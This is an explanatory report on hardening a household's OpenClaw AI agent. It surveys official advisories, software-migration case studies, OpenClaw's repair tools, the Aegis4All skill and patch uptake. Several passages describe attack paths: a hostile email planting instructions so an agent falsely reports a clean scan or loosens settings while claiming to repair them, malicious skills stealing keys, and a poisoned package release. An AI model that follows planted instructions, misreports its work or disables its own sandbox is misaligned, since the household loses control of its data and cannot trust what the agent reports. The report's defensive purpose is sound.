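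CISA (2026) released the six-authority guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not binding, and it addresses governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It recommends minimal privileges, isolation, and ways to return an agent to a known good state, which also suit a home. It also recommends that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. An organisation can train someone to do this, but at home the reviewer is Nora, which is a reason to block more actions by default and ask her to review fewer.

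China's national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, issued an alert about OpenClaw on 10 March 2026. The alert described OpenClaw's default settings as "extremely fragile" in one translation (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*) and "inherently weak" in another (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenClaw's developers call the same defaults "conservative". Each description fits part of the program, because the defaults tightly restrict who can contact the agent but put few limits on what it can do.

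According to a Chinese security alert described in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026), OpenClaw's default configurations allow access from any outside address and require no login for remote access. That doesn't match OpenClaw's documentation for an ordinary current installation. The alert may describe older versions, or the one-click cloud installations that major Chinese platforms were offering.

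Cui also reports that CNCERT and an industry association followed with guidelines on 22 March. The guidelines, which are not legally binding, advise individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated virtual machine or container, and not to run it with administrator rights. Singapore has also published advice, in IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

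Official advice on sensitive data is stricter than any of the defaults proposed here. The Chinese guidelines tell individuals not to store or process sensitive personal data in OpenClaw, and the six authorities tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Nora went against that advice on the first day by connecting the family mailbox. A separate mailbox for the school's messages would come much closer to following it.

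## How well has automatic migration worked in other software?

A safer default in the next version of OpenClaw might do nothing for Nora Pruitt, because she has already installed the program. When version 2.0 added permission modes, existing sessions kept their old settings. She would benefit from automatic migration, in which software moves an existing setup from an insecure setting to a safer one.

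Makers of databases, browsers and online accounts have had this problem for years. They and the internet providers have tried four approaches:

- The developers change the default for new installations only, and wait for people to replace their old ones.
- A silent update changes the program on existing machines without asking anyone.
- A forced change with notice tells people what will happen and when, and usually lets them delay it or opt out.
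- A network provider puts pressure on its customers, for example by cutting off their internet connection until they deal with the problem.

Only silent updates and forced changes are strictly automatic migration. The other two cases show what happens without it, because a new default doesn't change existing setups and a provider leaves the repair to the customer.

### A measure of success

The share of insecure setups that end up fixed is the product of four numbers:

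share fixed = reach × detection × successful repair × share not reversed

Reach is the share of insecure setups that get the new software or the message. Detection is the share of those in which the software recognises the insecure setting. A repair succeeds if the protection works afterwards and the program still does its job. The last number is the share of repaired setups whose owners keep the change.

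Suppose an update reaches 60% of insecure agents, recognises the problem in 80% of those, and repairs 70% of the problems it recognises, and that 90% of owners keep the repair. These rates are invented, but although each is fairly high, together they would secure only about 30% of the agents (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). Raising reach from 60% to 90% would bring the total to 45%, while it would rise only to 34% if every owner kept the repair.

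The formula doesn't account for owners who would have fixed the problem without help, so a fair test needs a comparison group. It also doesn't count damage to setups that worked well before the change. None of the cases below has data on all four numbers, so each is evidence about one or two of them.

### New defaults and old databases

MongoDB, a widely used database program, once accepted connections from any address by default. According to Help Net Security's *600TB of data exposed due to misconfigured MongoDB instances*, someone reported the problem in 2012 and the developers fixed it in 2014, although a maintenance release of an older version still had the open setting in April 2015.

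The number of open databases did not fall at first. SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015) reported a scan that found more than 39,000. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, separately counted at least 35,000 in *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, over 5,000 more than in its previous count. The most common version among them was a recent one that by default accepted connections only from the same machine. Two such versions made up about 12% of the total.

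Shodan suggested that some owners had loosened the new default, and that others had upgraded the program but kept their old configuration file, in which case the upgrade would not have changed their settings. Shodan also guessed that cloud companies were slow to update their ready-made installation images, so people were still installing old versions on new servers.

The delay did a lot of harm. In January 2017 Rapid7 (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet and reported that attackers were holding half of them to ransom. Carminati, Polino and Zanero (2020), in *NoSQL Breakdown*, scanned 67.7 million addresses at cloud companies between October 2019 and March 2020 and found 12,276 misconfigured databases of several kinds. That is about one per 5,500 addresses, but most addresses have no database, so it isn't the share of databases that were insecure.

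By January 2026, the number of fully open MongoDB servers had fallen by roughly nine-tenths from the 2015 scans, though the scans used different methods. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, found more than 200,000 servers that anyone could locate, of which about 3,100 (1.5%) were fully open. The new default doesn't explain the whole decline, since owners also retired old machines and the ransom attacks must have frightened some into acting. The decline took about a decade, and attackers had already wiped 1,416 of the roughly 3,100 servers that were still open.

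New insecure copies also keep appearing. Over three months, Morag found 763 container images on the public Docker Hub that set MongoDB to accept connections from anywhere. These images also require no login, so nothing protects the data once someone publishes the port. OpenClaw has an advantage here because it requires a working login on any gateway beyond loopback.

Redis, another database program, shows how few installations a new default can reach. In 2015 it listened on all network interfaces and required no login. SiliconANGLE reported a scan that found 35,330 open instances. According to SecurityWeek, only a few hundred ran the latest version, while roughly 10,000 ran version 2.6 or older. A safe default in the latest version would have reached about 1% of the open instances.

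### When people undo the new default

Jupyter Notebook is a program for writing and running code in a web browser. In December 2016 it began generating a random password at installation. Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022), in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, scanned the internet in June 2021 and found that most of the notebooks without a password ran releases from shortly after this change. Their owners had received the safer default and removed it. Many users had suddenly lost access to notebooks they had used for years, and an answer on the programming site Stack Overflow, viewed more than 80,000 times, explained how to remove the password while calling this "very unsafe".

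The same scan suggests that the new default still helped. Of the 9,549 Jupyter notebooks the researchers could reach, 313 (3.3%) had no login. The figure was 7.9% for Zeppelin, a similar program that shipped without a login by default. The two programs may attract different users, so the default might not explain the whole difference. The scan also misses people who removed the password on a machine that nobody outside can reach, where the risk is lower.

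Few owners repair an open server once it is running. Karl and colleagues found 4,221 hosts running programs of 18 kinds that anyone could take over, and checked them every three hours for four weeks. At the end, more than half were still open. Another 43% had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 139 hosts, about 3%, were online and fixed. The true number fixed may be lower, because some of these 139 were unfinished website installations, and a scan can't tell whether the owner completed the installation or an attacker did and locked the owner out.

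### Silent updates change code more easily than settings

The website program WordPress installs many of its own updates. Karl and colleagues compared the age of the software found in their scan. Website programs were the most current group, which they credited to these updates. Half of the website programs ran a version from May 2021 or later, a month or less before the scan. Half of the notebooks ran versions from before January 2020, and half of the control panels (web pages for managing a server or database) ran versions from before September 2019.

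WordPress made up more than 90% of the website programs, so the figure mostly reflects WordPress. Hosting companies may also have updated some of the sites themselves. But a gap of well over a year is still good evidence that automatic updates greatly improve reach.

Reach is only the first number in the formula, because an update can arrive without fixing the problem. The researchers were looking for programs whose owners had set them up in a way that let anyone run commands, and they point out that keeping such a program up to date doesn't protect it. An update replaces the program's code but normally leaves the owner's settings alone. Installing new code was enough to fix the January 2026 flaw that leaked OpenClaw's gateway token. But if Nora's sandbox is off, the update also has to change her configuration, and the developers have to decide whether she left it off on purpose.

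### Two-step login without waiting for volunteers

Google began enrolling people in two-step login automatically in 2021, after years of low voluntary take-up. Fortune (2021) reported that Google planned to enrol 150 million accounts that year and require YouTube creators to use two-step login by 1 November. Google's *Safer Internet Day 2022* (2022) announced that the company had enrolled over 150 million people and that account break-ins had fallen by 50%.

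It isn't clear what Google compared. 9to5Google quotes the company as comparing enrolled accounts with those not enrolled, but TechTarget quotes a decrease "among those users", which could also mean the same users before and after enrollment. Google also did not assign people at random. According to Neowin, it enrolled only accounts that were already correctly configured, and people who keep their account details in order may be more careful in other ways. The true effect could therefore be smaller than 50%. Choosing these accounts probably prevented many lockouts, but it left out people whose accounts needed more work.

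Microsoft published more about how it moved existing customers. In October 2019 it introduced "security defaults" for new tenants, the separate areas it sets up for each organisation's accounts. The defaults required everyone to register for a second login step and blocked older programs that couldn't use one. Weinert, who led Microsoft's work on login security, reported in *Introducing security defaults* (2020) that when the second step was voluntary, only about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered one.

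Tenants from before October 2019 stayed outside the programme for more than two years. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, then described how Microsoft would reach them:

1. It selected organisations that had not changed any security settings, and started with those that were not using the older login programs.
2. It notified their administrators by email and in Microsoft's message centre.
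3. From late June 2022, administrators saw a prompt when they signed in. They could accept the change, postpone it for up to 14 days or opt out.
4. Once the defaults were on, every user had another 14 days to register.

Few customers seem to reverse the change. In the first months, more than 65,000 tenants had the defaults and only a few hundred opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's more advanced controls. On an undated page about its built-in security, Microsoft reports that it enabled the defaults for 20 million customers on free tenants and that 94% keep them. That would make the last number in the formula 0.94. This figure may overstate how many customers choose to keep the defaults, because some free tenants are probably abandoned trials whose owners have no reason to opt out. The page also doesn't separate new customers from existing ones.

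Weinert also reported that organisations with the defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than tenants overall. The groups again differ in other ways, and attackers may be less interested in a small firm on a free plan. But Google's and Microsoft's figures both show fewer compromised accounts, and both companies reached far more people than any voluntary offer had.

### Did Chrome make its planned switch?

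Chrome's developers also gave a year's notice of a forced change. In October 2025, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would start asking users for permission before opening any public website over HTTP, the older, unencrypted way of connecting. Someone on the network between the user and the site can read or alter an HTTP connection. Users had been able to turn this protection on since 2022.

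*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on 21 October 2026 that the protection had been turned on by default for all users.

Google spent years preparing Chrome's warning about unencrypted connections. In 2015, 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used an encrypted connection. By about 2020 the share was 95% to 99%, so a warning would interrupt far fewer visits. The developers exempted local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where security certificates are difficult to get and attacks are less likely. They contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and tried the setting on a small percentage of users. They then planned to turn it on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection.

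*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early results showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no insecure-site warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Once a user approves a site, Chrome doesn't ask again unless they stay away from it for at least two weeks. Warnings this rare give people little chance to become habituated, whereas a simulated day with an agent involved ten or more prompts.

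These results measure how much the warning annoys users, not how well it protects them. Google has not reported how many people continue past the warning, how many attacks it has stopped, or what share of users have turned it off. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) explains how to turn it off in the settings. Chrome's reach is probably excellent, and its detection is simple.

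This preparation would be hard to repeat with agents. Chrome's developers could wait until almost every website supported the safer connection. But most OpenClaw users run commands directly on their computers every day, so turning on the sandbox for everyone would interrupt ordinary work unless OpenClaw's developers first made common tasks run inside it.

### Cutting off the connection

Internet providers can reach people whose devices never update. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a European provider whose customers had cameras, storage drives and other devices infected with Mirai. The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, limiting their connections to 41 approved sites, such as webmail, banking and security tools. Any other page led to a notice with instructions.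 Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken. The second group got only an email, and the third heard nothing for 14 days.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no detectable difference. Only half of the 16 email recipients interviewed remembered getting the message, and some customers had suspected a scam. Quarantine worked, though the groups were small. The cleanup rate under quarantine was 92%, but most infections would have ended anyway, so quarantine added only about 18 percentage points.

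Most infections probably ended without help because restarting a device usually removes Mirai. The device remains vulnerable, and in laboratory tests most devices were reinfected within an hour. Yet in an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only five showed signs of infection again over the following five months. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations for the low reinfection rate and found none satisfactory.

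An open agent gateway stays open after the computer restarts, so *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), a study of vulnerable servers on customers' connections, is a closer comparison. In that study, 87% of quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who got an email and over half of those who heard nothing. Many of these servers were online only briefly, which inflated the last figure.

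People can also leave quarantine without repairing anything. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,736 quarantines at a provider that let customers with infected machines release themselves easily the first two times. The quarantines involved 1,208 customers, so about 30% were repeats, though some of those may have been new infections.

A main weakness of this approach for agents is that a provider can see that a gateway is reachable from the internet, but not that the sandbox is off or that a skill is stealing keys. It would find nothing wrong with Nora's computer. Home internet providers would also probably miss most exposed agents, which seem to be on rented servers, whereas about 88% of the Mirai infections that the researchers located were on home broadband networks. A hosting company could quarantine a rented server in much the same way, though none of these studies tested that.

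### What a repair can break

Quarantine harmed some customers. Of the 137 quarantined in the Mirai study, 22 told the provider that they couldn't work. Some were running small businesses on a home connection. Fourteen complained about the disruption, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. About half called the help desk, which costs the provider money, and the researchers doubted that many providers would pay for this voluntarily.

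Software migration can cause similar problems, as when the Jupyter users lost access to their own work. A second login step can lock people out, but it can also help them regain access. Microsoft began requiring extra security details on its consumer accounts in the early 2010s, and Weinert reports that the share of people who recovered a forgotten password without help rose from under 20% in 2014 to over 90% in 2019. Account retention rose by more than 10% over the same years. Other things surely changed too, but the stricter rules evidently didn't drive customers away in large numbers.

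Some people respond to a bad update by turning updates off. This could do more harm than the migration prevented, because they then miss every later security fix. None of these cases includes data on how often this happens. The risk is a good reason to test a migration on a few users first, and to let people undo it without turning off all updates.

Wash and colleagues found in 2014 that automation can also leave people with mistaken beliefs about their own machines. Messages from quarantined customers to their provider show a similar misunderstanding. About a third had run a virus scanner on their PC, which can't remove Mirai from a camera. About 60% of them were clean after five days, while the other customers reached 60% in little more than one. But both groups reached 90% within two weeks, often because people had also unplugged the infected device. People can fix a problem without fully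 understanding it if one of the obvious actions works.

If a silent update turns on the sandbox and the calendar skill stops working, Nora will probably think the agent is broken. She may then do the wrong thing, such as asking the agent to fix itself or following a forum post that turns the sandbox off. A short Telegram message could prevent this by explaining what changed, why, and how to give the skill access to the one folder it needs. The gateway, not the agent, should send it. If the agent sent these notices, Nora would have trouble telling a real one from a fake one prompted by a hostile email.

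### Fast updates and poisoned releases

Fast updates also spread a malicious release quickly, as the Axios compromise shows. According to Zheng and colleagues, the malicious version of that code package contained a script that ran automatically during installation and downloaded a remote-control program for the victim's operating system (Windows, macOS or Linux). The attacker had taken over a package that people already trusted, so the malicious version came from the usual place under the usual name. An operator who chose a popular package and did everything correctly could still install it.

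One defence against malicious releases is to wait some days before installing any new version, in the hope that someone else discovers the problem first. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how easily attackers can reach the machine.

Suppose a program has four urgent security fixes a year, and an operator waits seven days before installing each one. That adds 28 days a year with a known flaw. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance of a poisoned release, which infects everyone who updates immediately but is always discovered within a week. Waiting avoids that 1% risk. If an exposed gateway has a 0.1% chance of attack on each extra day, waiting adds a risk of about 2.8%, so updating immediately is safer. If a gateway on loopback has a 0.01% chance per day, waiting adds only about 0.3%, so waiting is safer. Nobody has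 measured these rates for agents, but in this example the two risks are equal when the daily chance of attack is about 0.036%.

An exposed machine can be at high risk. When Karl and colleagues put 18 kinds of unprotected program on the internet as decoys, attackers took over seven of them within four weeks, some within hours. Those programs had no login, though, and a flaw that works only when the user clicks a link takes longer to exploit.

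Waiting to update also relies on other people installing the release sooner and finding its problems. If every operator waits a week, discovery depends on researchers who inspect new releases before anyone uses them. In a staged release, the developers choose a small share of machines to get the update first, watch for trouble and then send it to more, as Google did with Chrome's new setting. This limits the damage from a poisoned release or an honest mistake, and Nora doesn't have to decide how long to wait.

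Developers can also release different kinds of changes at different speeds. A fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting should go out within hours. A change that turns on the sandbox can come with two weeks' notice and a chance to postpone, following Microsoft's example, because it alters how the agent works and is much more likely to break something. Ordinary new features can wait longest.

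An attacker who has stolen a maintainer's credentials could bypass these delays by labeling a malicious release as urgent. Each urgent release therefore needs approval from a second person with separate credentials. That is a lot to ask of a small open-source project, but it is a smaller burden than asking every household to judge which updates are safe.

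## How well do agents' own repair tools fix insecure setups?

OpenClaw's repair tools leave most of the dangerous settings for the operator to change. `openclaw doctor --fix` repairs broken or outdated settings and data. `openclaw security audit --fix` looks for insecure settings and corrects a few of them.

Suppose Nora Pruitt installed OpenClaw before version 2.0. Her gateway listens only on loopback and pairing is on. But she chose a short gateway password, other accounts on the hall computer can read OpenClaw's files, and she never set up the sandbox.

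### What the two tools do

OpenClaw's *Doctor* describes how a repair works in the newer checks:

1. Doctor looks for a problem and records what it found, how serious it is and how to fix it.
2. If the repair changes the configuration file, OpenClaw first saves the old version. It keeps the five most recent copies.
3. Doctor makes the change, or reports that it skipped the repair or that the repair failed.
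4. After a successful repair, doctor looks for the same problem again. If it is still there, doctor prints a warning and does not count the repair as complete.

Some older checks don't follow this pattern yet. Checking again after a repair is a good safeguard against one that did nothing, but it only shows that the setting changed, not that the protection works.

Most of doctor's repairs keep the agent running, for example by updating renamed settings or replacing missing plugins. A few affect security. Doctor can convert Telegram usernames on the approved list to permanent account numbers, and a separate option creates a new gateway token.

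OpenClaw describes its security audit's automatic repair as "intentionally narrow". According to the July 2026 documentation, the repair switches open group chats to an approved list, turns log redaction back on, and tightens file permissions so that other accounts can't read or change OpenClaw's files. A later OpenClaw page, *Running the security audit*, doesn't mention redaction, probably because operators can no longer turn it off.

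With `--fix`, the audit makes its repairs before it prints its findings, according to *Security audit command reference*, so the findings describe the repaired setup. To find out whether her teenager's account could have read the model key, Nora has to run the audit without `--fix` first.

### Which findings get an automatic fix?

OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists more than 100 checks and marks 15 as automatically fixable. All 15 concern file permissions, and seven can be critical. The table shows these beside some other findings that matter to a household.

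| Finding | Severity | Does the audit fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other accounts can change the configuration or stored credentials | Critical | Yes |
| Every account can read the configuration file | Critical | Yes |
| Other accounts can read stored keys, conversations or logs | Warning | Yes |
| The gateway accepts outside connections without a login | Critical | No |
| The gateway is on loopback without a login, and a proxy may expose it | Critical | No |
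| The gateway token is blank or a placeholder | Critical | No |
| The gateway token or password is short | Warning | No |
| Anyone can send the agent private messages | Critical | No |
| Commands run with full access to the computer | Warning or critical | No |
| Someone filled in the sandbox settings but left the sandbox off | Warning | No |
| A skill contains suspicious code (deep audit only) | Warning or critical | No |

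File permissions keep out other accounts on the same computer. They do little against a stranger who reaches the gateway, a hostile email, a malicious skill or a mistake by the agent, because each does harm through the account that owns the files. The repair would help Nora more if she moved the agent to its own account, because it would then block the family's accounts from accessing the agent's keys.

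The developers have a sensible reason for stopping there. Tightening a file permission rarely breaks anything, but moving the gateway to loopback could cut off an operator who is working from another machine, and turning on a sandbox could stop half of the agent's skills from working. Operators still have to make these riskier changes themselves.

OpenClaw's two descriptions don't quite agree about group chats. The audit supposedly closes open groups, yet the catalogue marks every finding about open groups as not fixable. Those findings combine an open group with something else, such as command-line access, so the repair may close the group without resolving the whole finding.

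The sandbox is a bigger gap. Someone who filled in the sandbox settings but left the sandbox off gets a warning, while the catalogue lists no check for a household that never set one up. The catalogue isn't exhaustive, so such a check may exist. Nora might also get a warning that commands run with full access, but the documentation calls this "the chosen default" for a trusted operator, which gives her little reason to change it.

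### Where doctor stops

Doctor shows questions only when someone runs it in a terminal. If Nora requests a repair over Telegram, or the computer runs doctor on a schedule, it skips the questions and any step that needs an answer. For example, it finds conversation files that no session uses any more, but doesn't archive them without confirmation. Those files can contain keys that someone pasted into a chat.

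Changes to the gateway service, the entry that tells the operating system how to start the gateway, also need confirmation or a separate command. When doctor runs with `--fix` and no terminal, it normally reports a missing or outdated service but doesn't install or rewrite it. This precaution is reasonable because a mistake could keep the agent from starting while Nora is at the dental practice.

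Doctor's advice about Docker is harder to defend. If the sandbox is turned on but Docker isn't available, doctor suggests either installing Docker or turning the sandbox off, and it gives a ready-to-paste command for turning it off. A person who wants the warning to go away will probably choose that option, which also removes the protection. An agent told to clear all of doctor's warnings might do the same.

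### A repair tool for people without training

Zheng and colleagues built a skill called Aegis4All to help non-technical people with the steps that OpenClaw's own tools leave to them. The user types "safe check" for a scan, "inject rules" to give the agent safety rules, and "show guide" for instructions. The scan runs OpenClaw's security audit, then its own checks, including one for a missing sandbox. The score starts at 100 and drops by up to seven points for each failed check, or half as much for a warning.

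Zheng and colleagues tested the skill on one Linux and one Windows installation. The score rose from 58 to 76 on Linux and from 62.5 to 76.5 on Windows. On Linux, the skill repaired pairing for private messages, approved lists for groups, and logging. On Windows, it repaired the approval of other devices and a `.gitignore` file, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of a code project.

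The scores are a weak measure of safety. The two Windows repairs added 14 points, so each must have counted for the maximum of seven, even though a `.gitignore` file does nothing for a family that doesn't publish code. On Linux, the pairing check failed because the configuration had no pairing policy. OpenClaw uses pairing by default, so part of the gain probably came from writing down a protection that was already on. That failure looks like a false alarm, although Zheng and colleagues report none.

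The Linux scan had also failed the installation for lacking a sandbox and storing keys in plain text, but the list of repaired items includes neither.

Aegis4All also left the agent in its original user account. Moving it to a limited account would have stopped the gateway, and with it the agent doing the work. Someone would then have had to reconnect the chat channels by hand. Prepaid billing needed changes on another company's website, so the skill could only explain it. A limited account and prepaid billing are among the most valuable protections for Nora, and an agent can't easily add either one to itself.

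The team also tried the skill with ten volunteers who had no background in computing. All ten completed the scan and applied at least one fix, and their average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six completed all the repairs, and all six were among the seven who said they understood the guides. The three who found the guides confusing completed only some of the repairs.

This is encouraging, because people like Nora can evidently start a repair and get some benefit from it. It also suggests that the wording of a guide matters more than the commands. But the study had only ten volunteers, and they were following a set task, whereas Nora would first have to think of running a scan. The study had no comparison group using OpenClaw's own tools or a printed checklist. The researchers built both the skill and the score, and they didn't test whether the repaired agents resisted attacks or whether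 people kept the changes.

Participants' ratings of their own abilities changed only modestly. Their confidence in configuring an assistant rose from 2.40 to 2.90 on a five-point scale but was still the lowest of the eight items. They rated the skill's usability 63.5 out of 100, and gave their lowest usability rating to the statement that most people could learn it quickly.

### Should an agent secure itself?

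Asking the agent is easiest for Nora, because she already talks to it every day. It can explain a finding in ordinary language and find the right command. But the repair then depends on a model that a hostile email may already have influenced. An agent with planted instructions in its working files could falsely report a clean scan, or loosen a setting while claiming to repair it.

With the user's approval, the Aegis4All skill wrote 146 lines of rules into files that the agent reads at the start of each session. These rules are more durable than Summer Yue's instruction to wait, but the model may still fail to follow them. OpenClaw's documentation describes such rules as "soft guidance" and attributes firm enforcement to sandboxing, tool limits and approved lists.

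A security skill can itself be a risk. ClawHub carries one that inspects the gateway, credentials, channels and network, and the site flags it for suspicious patterns. The flag doesn't prove that the skill is malicious, because an honest audit also has to look for keys and open ports. Nora has no good way to tell whether the skill is honest, and a wrong guess could expose her credentials.

Doctor is safer in this respect because it runs fixed checks and doesn't need a model to judge each repair. According to OpenClaw's *Doctor CLI*, when someone requests an update by chat, doctor checks between repair steps that this person still has the owner's permissions. If the real owner revokes those permissions partway through, doctor stops making changes. This check wouldn't help if a hostile email had tricked the agent into making the request in Nora's name.

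A better division of work is for the agent to explain the problem and for a separate program to change the settings.

### Did people install the January fix?

Repairs can't help installations that never get the new software. The link flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.1.29 is a useful test because the update alone was enough to remove it.

HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* repeats SecurityScorecard's widely quoted figure that 78% of exposed instances were still running older versions. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a review of the company's research, gives the numbers behind it. Of the control pages in the scan, 39.5% had the title "Clawdbot Control" and 38.5% had "Moltbot Control", which add up to 78%. The other 22.0% had "OpenClaw Control".

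The figure is therefore a count of page titles rather than version numbers. According to Rao's *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care*, the name changed to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw on 29 or 30 January. The fix came out on 29 January, so an instance whose page showed an old name probably lacked it, though the dates are too close to be certain about every Moltbot page. The split also excludes instances that showed no control page. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that only 23,505 of the 40,214 instances had an active one.

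The 78% figure is a decent rough estimate of the share of exposed control pages that lacked the fix soon after it came out. SecurityScorecard published its research on 9 February, only 11 days after the release, and many careful people take longer than that to update, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would update eventually.

SecurityScorecard itself reported that 35.4% of deployments were vulnerable to an attacker running commands, which matches the 15,200 out of 42,900 in HEAL Security's article. If 78% lacked the fix, at least 78% were open to the link flaw, so the company must have used a narrower test for the 35.4% figure.

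A later count covers exposed instances but not their versions. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, found 63,070 live instances through Censys on 31 March. It compares this with SecurityScorecard's February figure of 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%, but the two companies use different methods. Censys's own count rose threefold from 21,639 in January, although Censys also changed how it searched. Neither comparison shows how many owners repaired anything because, as CyberDesserts points out, an agent that disappears from a scan may be just as insecure behind a closed port.

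Later security fixes have made it harder for outsiders to count which versions are in use. Until version 2026.3.31, the control page revealed its version to anyone who requested it, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026). Since version 2026.4.22, the page's start-up data has required a login, according to OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026). These changes protect operators, but a scan that relied on this data would now mostly detect the versions of old installations.

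The best before-and-after measurement is of Ollama, a program for running AI models on your own hardware. Like OpenClaw, it listens on loopback when installed normally and on all interfaces in its Docker image. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet almost daily for a year and found Ollama at 152,137 addresses. For each of five security fixes, they checked what had happened by the end of the scans to the addresses that had been running a version older than the fix.

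Only 0.43% to 2.90% of those addresses had upgraded, depending on the fix. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran an old version. Yet the overall share of outdated installations sometimes fell quickly. For one fix, it dropped from 61.0% to 41.0% in two months, mostly because old installations disappeared and new ones used newer software. A falling share of old versions is therefore poor evidence that owners are updating.

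The upgrade rate may be somewhat too low, because an owner who updated and then moved to a new IP address or put the server behind a firewall counts as having disappeared. Most of the addresses that the researchers could classify also belonged to cloud and hosting companies rather than homes. Even so, if OpenClaw's operators behave at all similarly, relying on manual updates will leave many old installations in place.

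### Nora's installation

The share of insecure setups that end up fixed depends on how many owners run the tools, how often the tools detect the problem, how often they repair it successfully, and how many owners keep the change. Suppose 30% of households with an installation like Nora's install the current version and run both tools.

| Problem | Reach | Detection | Successful repair | Kept | Share fixed |
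|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts can read the files | 30% | 95% | 95% | 98% | 27% |
| The gateway password is short | 30% | 95% | 60% | 90% | 15% |
| Nobody set up the sandbox | 30% | 0% | – | – | 0% |

Most of these rates are invented. The 60% comes from the six in ten volunteers who completed their repairs with Aegis4All, and is probably too high for someone working alone. The 0% is there because OpenClaw's catalogue has no check for the problem. Until the software can detect it, a better repair or a clearer guide can't improve the result in the last row.

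If OpenClaw added that check and delivered the repair through automatic updates, about 45% of these households could get a working sandbox. This assumes that the updates reach 80% of households, the check detects 95% of the insecure setups it reaches, 70% of repairs succeed, and 85% of owners keep the change. Most of the remaining losses would come from repairs that fail and owners who undo them.

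### A safer way to migrate an old setup

The following procedure combines the useful parts of doctor with fixes for the problems doctor doesn't handle. A small program outside the agent should run it, so that the repair can continue while the gateway restarts. No agent project is known to have tested the whole procedure.

1. **Back up.** The program saves a dated copy of the configuration where the agent can't change it. Doctor's five rotating copies aren't enough, because a long repair could overwrite the original. The backup may contain keys, and Rao warns that credentials people thought they had deleted can survive in such files. The program should therefore restrict access to the copy and delete it after, say, 30 days.

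2. **Change the easily reversible settings first.** It tightens the file permissions, converts usernames to permanent account numbers and replaces Nora's short password with a long random token. It passes the new token to her approved devices before it cancels the old password. None of this should interrupt the agent's ordinary work.

3. **Keep remote access working.** Nora can skip this step because she uses Telegram. For someone who opens the control page from work, the program first sets up a private network and waits until the phone has connected through it. Only then does it move the gateway to loopback. If an exposed gateway has no login, it should add one immediately, without waiting for the new route.

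4. **Try the sandbox before requiring it.** The program runs a few of the agent's regular tasks in the sandbox with harmless test data, such as adding an event to an empty calendar. If a skill needs another folder, Nora can add that one folder. If Docker is missing, the program offers to install it or uses isolation built into the operating system. It doesn't offer "turn the sandbox off" as an equally good repair.

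5. **Verify the protection and the agent's work.** The program tries to connect without a token and to open a test file outside the permitted folder. Both attempts should fail. It then checks that a Telegram message gets an answer and that the agent can still read the school's email.

6. **Report in one sentence.** The gateway could send Nora this message: "Your agent can now open only its own folder, and you can change this at the hall computer." A longer report can wait on the control page for anyone who wants it.

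7. **Allow rollback.** For a few weeks, Nora can undo each change separately at the computer. If the calendar stops working, she can then relax one folder rule and keep the new token. The agent can't use this control, and rolling back must never restore a gateway without a login or a version with a known serious flaw.

The outside program could also move the agent to a limited account, which Aegis4All could not do. It would create the account, copy the agent's files into it, and prepare a second gateway there while the old one kept running. Nora would have to be at the computer for the switch, since some chat channels might need a new login. If the new gateway failed its checks, the program would start the old one again.

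If the gateway was open to the internet without a login, the program should also assume that someone copied its credentials and show the operator where to replace each one, starting with the email account.
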